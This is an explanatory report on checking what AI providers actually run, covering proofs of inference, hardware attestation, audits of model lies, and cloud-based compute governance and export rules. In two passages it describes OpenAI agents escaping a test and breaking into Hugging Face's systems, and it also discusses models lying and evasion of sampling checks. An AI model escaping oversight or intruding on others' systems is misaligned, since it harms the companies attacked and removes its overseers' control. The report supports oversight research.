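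Even so, proving times have dropped quickly. In 2024 a system called zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove one pass of a model with 13 billion weights over 2,048 tokens. Ong and colleagues estimated that proving an answer of 2,000 tokens would take 23 days, but they assumed a separate proof for each token, when one proof can cover the whole text.

In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved 4,096 tokens of a model with 32 billion weights in 92.5 seconds on a single accelerator, or 44 tokens a second. This took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model without a proof and cost 6.4 cents, or about $16 per million tokens. Xia and colleagues list a similar speed, 53 tokens a second, from the company Attestable. If a provider proved only one request in a hundred, chosen after it had answered, Solberg's method would raise its computing costs by about half.

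Each of Solberg's proofs is 135 megabytes and takes a processor 19 seconds to check. The proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would reveal the weights, so they suit open models. Solberg also describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that hides the weights. It has proved answers from Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights, with proofs of about 19 megabytes. But it handles only 1,024 tokens at a time and by default proves only the next token after them.

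Whole-number models also behave slightly differently from the originals. Solberg's version of Qwen2.5-32B had the same most probable token as the original at only 86% of positions. Two newer models in the same format scored within two percentage points of their originals on standard tests, so the loss of quality seems small. The proof applies to the whole-number model, so a provider would have to sell that version instead of the original.

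Much faster proofs check only part of the calculation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider commits to all the intermediate results and then reveals a few that the customer can check. Committing takes 6 milliseconds, whereas zkLLM took 388 seconds on the same model. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes a related method for models with up to 70 billion weights. It also warns that in a similar scheme, a committed record can contain false steps outside the part that someone checks.

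A customer's chance of catching cheating by checking a sample of steps depends on the provider's motive. A provider trying to save money has to skip most of the work, so most steps will be wrong and a small sample will expose it. But changing one answer may take only a single false step. If the record has 1,000 steps and the customer checks 20 at random, they will miss the false one 98% of the time.

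Proofs of training are further from practical use. Xia and colleagues report that proving one step of fine-tuning took two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion weights, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At that rate, proving the training of a leading model would be infeasible.

### Attestation by protected hardware

A proof shows that a calculation was correct, but not who could read the data. Confidential computing is meant to protect the data as well. Besides encrypting a program's memory, the processor produces an attestation, a signed statement of which software is running. It works like this:

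1. The chip's maker builds a secret key into each chip and signs a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the machine starts, the chip calculates a hash of the first piece of software before running it. That software does the same for the next piece, and so on. These hashes are called *measurements*, and no program can erase its own.
3. The customer's program sends the machine a random number.
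4. The chip signs a report that contains the measurements, the random number and a new encryption key from the protected software.
5. The customer's program checks the signature against the maker's certificate. The random number shows that the report is not an old one. The program then compares the measurements with a list of software it accepts.
6. If everything matches, it encrypts the question with the new key, so that only the protected software can read it.

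If the protected software also measures the weights, the report covers the model too. Recent Nvidia accelerators support this, and models usually run almost as fast with protection as without it.

But a measurement identifies software without showing whether it is safe, so a customer learns very little from the hash of an unknown program. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, uses servers with Apple's own chips to handle AI requests that are too demanding for a phone. Apple publishes every version of the server software so that outside researchers can download it and look for ways it might leak data. It also enters each version's measurements in a public log that it can add to but not secretly change. The phone encrypts a request only for servers whose measurements are in the log.

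The software is designed to delete each request after answering it, and it gives Apple's administrators no way to log in. Another company relays the requests and hides the sender's internet address, which makes it hard to direct one person's questions to a compromised server. Users still have to trust Apple a great deal, since it makes the chips, certifies their keys and runs the data centres. The log mainly prevents Apple from running spying software without either publishing it or tampering with its own chips.

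Researchers with physical access to the machine have broken hardware protections of this kind. This is a serious weakness in the cloud because the provider always has that access. Attestation therefore protects customers well against a curious administrator or a hacker who gets into the control plane, but less well against a provider determined to read their data.

A signed report also does not show where the machine is, but the reply time limits how far away it can be. If a chip returns the signed random number within 5 milliseconds, it is at most 500 km away, given the speed of light in glass fibre. The provider can make a machine seem further away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem closer unless someone has copied the chip's key.

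### The methods compared

| Method | What it can check | Cost | Whom the customer has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs and certificates | Location, access and amount of computing, in general | Low, since the records mostly exist | The provider and the auditor it pays |
| Comparing answers | Which model usually runs | Cents to a few dollars per audit | The provider, not to treat test questions differently |
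| Running a sample again | Model, input and settings for the answers checked | Less than the original work, for each answer checked | Whoever repeats the calculation |
| Cryptographic proof | That a committed model gave this answer to this input | 41 to 50 times plain execution, in Solberg's system | Nobody at the provider |
| Attestation | Which software runs, sometimes which model, and who can read the data | Usually a small loss of speed | The chip's maker, and whoever guards the machine |

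The methods work best together. A bank that rents accelerators might use attestation to keep its data private, time the replies to confirm which country the machines are in, and have an auditor repeat a few hundred calculations a month. These checks would not rule out misuse of the provider's other machines.

### What auditors of AI systems need

Auditors of AI often want to know more than which model ran, such as whether it discriminates, lies to users or could help someone attack a computer network. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes how little access an auditor may get. After OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation. They had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance. They could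 not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

Goyal and colleagues measured how much auditors gain from access to a model's internal calculations, more questions and answers, and compute for analysing them. They trained small neural networks as auditors and tested them with many combinations of these three resources.

The auditor mostly needed data and compute to measure whether a model treated two groups differently. Seeing inside the model hardly helped, because this kind of bias is a difference between average outputs, which anyone can estimate with enough queries.

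When the developer might cheat by returning the model's answer to a different question, the auditor needed numbers from inside the model, which were harder to reconcile with the wrong question. An auditor who saw only the final answers did no better than chance, however many it saw. The models in these two experiments were tiny classifiers, so the exact figures may not apply to large language models.

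The third experiment used four real language models with 24 to 72 billion weights, and the auditor had to spot lies. Goyal and colleagues measured how often it rated a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest answer, where guessing gives 50%. The auditor scored 90% when it had 3,000 examples but saw only the text and its word probabilities. When it could see one internal layer, it scored 92% with 100 examples and 98% with 3,000. Seeing more layers added almost nothing. A developer worried about trade secrets could therefore reveal a single layer and lose little of the benefit of full access.

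However, the auditors had learned from models instructed to lie. On new kinds of lies, their average score fell to 67%, even with full access and all the data. For one kind, in which a model deliberately chose a wrong answer because the user had harmful plans, looking more closely inside the model made the auditors slightly less accurate.

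## Oversight of AI through cloud providers

A government that wants to know who is training powerful AI models can ask the companies that own the machines, so that it doesn't have to rely only on what developers report. A few cloud providers have records on most large customers, and metered services leave evidence of unusual use. For example, American police have found indoor cannabis farms partly through electricity bills, because the lamps use far more power than an ordinary home.

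Using control over computing hardware to make and enforce rules for AI is called compute governance. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, base the case for it on four properties of compute:

- It is *detectable*, because training a leading model takes thousands of chips in buildings that draw a great deal of power.
- It is *excludable*. A chip is a physical object, so its owner can stop someone from using it, whereas anyone with a copy of an algorithm or a dataset can pass it on.
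- It is *quantifiable*, because people can count chips, hours and operations.
- Few companies supply it. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the lithography machines needed for them.

The first three properties hold best for very large computations, whereas a single accelerator is fairly easy to hide.

### Four roles for the provider

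*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes making cloud providers intermediaries between governments and AI developers. Governments already use other businesses this way. Airlines must check passengers' identities and refuse some of them boarding, and banks must keep records and stop illegal payments. The proposal gives cloud providers four roles.

| Role | What the provider would do | Feasibility in 2024, according to Heim and colleagues |
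|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protect the buildings, machines and networks that hold a developer's weights | Good enough against opportunistic thieves, but not against a state's hackers |
| Record keeper | Keep records of who used how much compute | High, since providers already do this |
| Verifier | Check who the customer is, what kind of work it runs and how much | Likely for very large workloads, but checking code or training data would mean reading them |
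| Enforcer | Refuse, slow down or cut off customers who break the rules | High for a whole account, but not yet possible for a single model |

A law could give providers some of these roles without the others. For example, it could require them to keep records and hand them over only under a warrant, without making them punish anyone. Enforcement is the riskiest role because mistakes do so much harm, as Railway found when Google wrongly suspended its account. Heim and colleagues therefore also suggest milder measures, such as reducing a customer's compute during an investigation, and a process for appeals.

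Before a provider can do much of this, it has to know who its customers are. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, want the United States to adapt banks' identity checks for this purpose. The government would set a compute threshold and keep adjusting it to cover the most advanced models and few others. It would tell providers which records to keep and which customers to report, hire enough experts to run the scheme, and persuade other countries to adopt it. Ansari adds that under this proposal providers would count each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of the threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code.

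These checks should be easier than a bank's because few customers rent compute on this scale. But a company that wants to hide its identity can rent through a shell company. For such cases, Heim and colleagues recommend copying the more thorough checks that banks make on risky customers, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on who ultimately owns the business.

A more ambitious proposal would require a licence to use large amounts of compute. Critics cited by Sastry and colleagues object that licences could keep out new competitors, concentrate power, and let the regulated companies capture their regulator. These objections apply less to identity checks, which cost little compared with training a leading model.

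### What a provider can see from outside

In October 2023, President Biden's executive order on AI required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If an accelerator does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of an H100's top speed with 16-bit numbers, training a model at that threshold takes 2.5 × 10¹¹ accelerator-seconds, or about 69 million accelerator-hours. To finish in 90 days, a developer needs about 32,000 accelerators. At $2.95 an hour each, they cost about $205 million, and at 1.3 kilowatts each, they draw 42 megawatts. Heim and colleagues estimate that the run would take 60,000 H100s, which implies that each chip does about half as much useful work. Under either estimate, the purchase is large enough to be obvious from a cloud provider's invoices.

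The invoice gives an upper limit on how much the customer computed. It doesn't show whether the customer used the 32,000 accelerators to train one model above the threshold, train ten models below it, or answer users' questions.

Measurements of power use and network traffic can help to distinguish training a model from running it to answer users' questions. In a large training run, tens of thousands of accelerators work at a fairly constant rate, exchange data with one another in regular patterns and communicate little with the internet. Accelerators that answer questions constantly send and receive internet traffic, and their load follows the users' waking hours. Six cloud providers told Heim and colleagues that they often collect such measurements already to improve their services.

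Software can learn these patterns. One program, trained on records of more than 3,000 workloads from a supercomputer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, distinguished ten types of AI model with 95% accuracy. But researchers in this field mostly ran the workloads themselves, on only a few kinds of hardware, so workloads in real data centres would probably be harder to classify.

An error rate of 5% would also be too high if a provider applied such a program to everyone. Suppose 10,000 customers include 10 who are training very large models. The program would find nine or ten of them and wrongly flag about 500 others, so only about one alarm in 50 would be correct. The provider can avoid most of these false alarms by checking only its largest customers. If only 20 customers rent tens of thousands of accelerators, the program makes about one mistake, and an employee can ask those customers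 what they are doing.

Some customers may try to disguise their work, for example by adding pointless network traffic. This would slow their training, but Ansari notes that nobody has systematically tested how well the programs work against such disguises.

A developer may find it easier to split the work among providers. Suppose it trains a model on 32,000 accelerators for three weeks at each of four providers in turn, moving the weights each time. Each provider sees only about a quarter of the 10²⁶ operations. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to record the rate of computing as well as the total, since a customer using 32,000 accelerators stands out after one day. A developer could also use many smaller clusters at the same time, which newer training methods have made more practical. Then neither the total nor the rate would look unusual to any one provider, and the providers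 would have to compare records to detect the training run.

### Why inference is harder to oversee

Someone who measures only power and traffic cannot tell a question about repairing a program from one about breaking into it, because the two can be equally long, run on the same accelerators in the same pass, and cost the same to answer. Even someone who reads the questions may not know which is harmful, because a security engineer and a thief can ask the same thing.

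Microsoft had a similar problem with Unit 8200, because its business records showed how much the unit stored but not what.

Inference also accounts for most AI compute. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate by Amazon's cloud division that inference made up 90% of its AI workload. Training, which providers can recognise more easily, therefore takes up the smaller share.

A provider can at least see how much inference a customer runs, and would notice if someone ran thousands of copies of a model as agents. For smaller amounts of inference, the AI developer can monitor use better, because it receives the questions and can screen them. But when a customer rents accelerators to run an open model, no developer screens the questions. Renting a server with eight H100s costs about $24 an hour, so a provider may have thousands of such customers.

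Ansari (2026) explains in *Beyond Training* that identity checks are also harder for inference than for training. Few customers train large models, and they commit to long jobs. Requests to a finished model arrive in huge numbers, often from other programs, and the person behind a request may be a customer of the cloud provider's customer.

Rules based on training compute can also miss models that gain capability from the compute they use when answering. A model can do better on hard problems if it reasons for longer, or tries many times and keeps the best answer. In Ansari's illustration, a capability that would take 10²⁶ operations of training might take only 10²⁴ if the developer uses more compute on each answer. At the speed assumed above, the smaller training run would need about 320 accelerators for 90 days instead of 32,000.

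Ansari assessed 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference. Fifteen rely on technology that a large provider already uses commercially. None of the 20 would be adequate against a state that runs the model itself.

### The law in late 2026

Biden's order also told the Department of Commerce to make cloud providers report foreign customers who trained very large models. On 29 January 2024 the department proposed a rule to carry this out. According to Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence*, the rule would have required American providers and their foreign resellers to identify their customers, monitor them and report to the government. The identity checks would have applied to every foreign customer, however small, because the rule also implemented a 2021 order against cyberattacks. Critics doubted that the checks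 would stop hackers and thought they would invade privacy and drive business abroad.

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the AI part of the rule. The 2021 order remained, but AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, lists the rule as proposed, not enacted. The United States therefore has no general rule requiring cloud providers to identify customers who train large models.

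The United States does have a narrower rule about Chinese companies. It has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips in, say, Malaysia. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls, had decided in 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014.

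The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) largely closed this gap on 19 November 2026. It applies to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, a group that includes China. The main requirements are:

- Anyone who exports advanced chips, or passes them on abroad, needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide a significant amount of compute to such a company.
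- If a foreign data centre already has the chips and later starts to serve such a company, its owner or operator needs a licence.
- A data centre that was already doing so has 90 days to get a licence, until 17 February 2027, or it may face restrictions on future chip purchases.
- Chip exporters, data centres and foreign chip factories have to investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers.

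Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the limit for a significant amount as 12 million in "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s. A company with that many would need more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ operations, but it could train a model like Covenant-72B in under three weeks. So the American government applies a much stricter limit to Chinese customers than Biden's order applied to anyone.

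The rule mostly avoids the need to tell training from inference, because the licence depends on who the customer is and how much it rents. But it exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts for a social network. A data centre that relies on this exemption has to know what its customer is running, and may have to trust the customer's description.

American export law treats awareness that something is highly probable as knowledge of it, so a data centre can't protect itself by ignoring obvious signs of Chinese ownership. A customer might still rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated companies and stay below the limit at each. The rule adds up compute across "linked data centers", but only if they share resources and work as a unit. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to check whether theirs count as linked.

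Because the rule is based on exports, it does not appear to cover chips that never leave the United States. The 2024 proposal would have covered customers such as a Chinese company that rents accelerators in Virginia.

The European Union regulates the developers instead. Its AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk. About 3,200 accelerators would reach that threshold in 90 days. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold, or of learning that the model will reach it. The developer must also test the model, protect it against theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

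The AI Act does not require cloud providers to check any of this. Ansari points out that the EU, like the United States and Britain, relies on the developers' own figures for compute. A separate EU directive requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment, enough for roughly 400 H100s, to report their energy use and data traffic. These reports show where large data centres are, but not who uses them or what for.

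### Developers that own their machines

Cloud providers can act as intermediaries only if they are independent of the developers. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, which mostly use their parent companies' machines, accounted for 52% of the compute that the five leading developers used in December 2025.

Heim and colleagues anticipated this. They want the rules to cover companies that supply compute to themselves, so that Google could not avoid the rules by calling its training runs internal. This would close the legal gap, but the government would again rely on the developer's own report. Invoices to an outside customer are also hard to falsify because they feed into two companies' accounts, but a company that uses its own machines need not issue any.

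A chip registry could provide some independent evidence. Governments would require companies to report sales and transfers of advanced chips, so an inspector would know roughly how many Meta had bought and could ask what each group of chips was being used for. Google designs its own TPUs, but other companies manufacture them and could report how many they deliver.

Providers that invest in their customers have a different conflict of interest. For example, Microsoft's stake in OpenAI could lose value if Microsoft reported OpenAI for breaking a rule. Heim and colleagues think such partners have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports. They suggest spot checks, whistleblower protection, licences that a dishonest provider could lose, and limits on the closest partnerships.

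These conflicts matter more for enforcement than for record-keeping. Microsoft already has to bill OpenAI correctly, so reporting the number of accelerator-hours would add little expense. It would lose far more money by stopping a training run it has helped to pay for, so a government that wants a run stopped should give the order itself.

### Models that leave the cloud

Once a model's weights are public, nobody can stop others from using it. At four bits per weight, a model with 30 billion weights takes up 15 gigabytes and fits on a good laptop. Its user doesn't need a cloud provider and can remove the model's safeguards with a little more training. Ansari concludes that oversight through large cloud companies would leave such use unsupervised.

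Supporters can reply that someone has to train an open model before anyone can download it, and training the most capable ones still requires large clusters. Oversight of training could therefore give a government some warning before a developer releases the weights. It might also give the developer a reason to test the model before deciding whether to publish it.

This reply works only for developers within the government's reach, and many of the strongest open models come from China. The remote-access rule will show how much a foreign government can slow such developers by denying them rented chips. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026) cites unnamed sources who say that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely. If they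 are right, a government can withhold enough compute to delay a capable developer, but not to stop it.

### Privacy and trade secrets

Records of training runs are mostly information about companies, which European data protection law restricts much less than information about people, but they can still contain trade secrets. A rival who knows that a developer has rented 32,000 accelerators until March can guess how big its next model will be and when it will appear. Google already knows such rental details about Anthropic, which rents its TPUs. If all providers compared their records to catch customers who split training runs between providers, Amazon, Microsoft and Google would each learn about the others' customers. A regulator could compare the records instead, so that providers wouldn't have to see one another's.

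The objection is much stronger for inference, because overseeing it involves people's private conversations. Foreign customers also have reason to worry about what governments would do with the access. Heim and colleagues note that in 2022 the US government used its surveillance powers to demand access to between 42,000 and 43,996 Microsoft accounts. A 2017 Chinese law requires companies to help the country's intelligence services.

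To limit the intrusion, providers could report a customer only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. They could also report the customer to its own government, if that country is an ally. Attestation might let a customer prove a single fact about a training run without revealing anything else, but developers have not yet shown that this works in everyday use.

Customers who dislike the rules can also move to a country without them. Heim and colleagues use the international rules against money laundering as a model for preventing this. Countries that ignore those rules risk losing access to American banks, and countries that refused to oversee compute could lose access to advanced chips. This would work only while the United States and its allies control the supply of those chips, and it could harm their chip industry.

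### Mueller's objection

Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thinks the whole approach starts from a mistake. In *It's Just Distributed Computing* (2025), he argues that AI grew out of devices, networks, data and software that people have been developing for decades. He concludes that AI is distributed computing, and that governments cannot regulate it separately without controlling nearly all computing. He prefers rules for particular uses. For example, a law on medical devices can cover a program that diagnoses cancer, whatever technique it uses.

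The same accelerators can train a chatbot, simulate the climate or choose advertisements, and the same model can run in a data centre or on a laptop. A regulator who tried to oversee every computation that might count as AI would have to inspect a huge number of ordinary customers.

Defenders of compute governance answer that their proposal is narrower. A government can ask who has rented 32,000 connected accelerators without defining AI, and very few companies have rented that many. Rules for particular uses may also come too late or fit badly. When OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems, nobody was yet using them for anything that a medical or financial regulator supervises. Mueller's side could reply that the law already prohibits breaking into computers. But that law mostly takes effect after the damage, while a report on a training run can reach the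 government before anyone uses the model.

The defenders' answer depends on powerful models continuing to need huge clusters. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 1.2 × 10²⁴ in four years. 400 accelerators could do that in 90 days, at a cost of about $2.5 million in today's prices. Governments would then have to give up on overseeing models of that capability, or lower the threshold and inspect many more customers. Lowering the threshold would bring them closer to the general control of computing that Mueller warns about.

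### Evaluators inside the developer

Two AI developers have let outsiders observe their work from inside the company. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. OpenAI described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each organisation has an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

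These evaluators can learn things such as how a model behaves, what its developer plans to do with it and whether staff have raised concerns, which a cloud provider cannot see from power use and invoices. They can also study how the developer uses a model internally before release. This makes them far more useful than a cloud provider for judging whether a particular model is dangerous.

Outside evaluators depend on the developer's consent. Anthropic compares the METR staff to the examiners who work permanently inside large banks, but those examiners have legal powers, and a bank cannot send them away. A developer with something to hide may never invite evaluators. A cloud provider has records on all its customers, including those who would refuse an evaluator.

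The two kinds of oversight could also check each other. Suppose a cloud provider's invoices show that a developer used 69 million accelerator-hours in a quarter, but the training records evaluators see inside the company account for only 50 million. The other 19 million hours would be enough for about 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations, above the European threshold. Idle machines, failed runs and small experiments might explain the difference, but the evaluators would know to ask about it.
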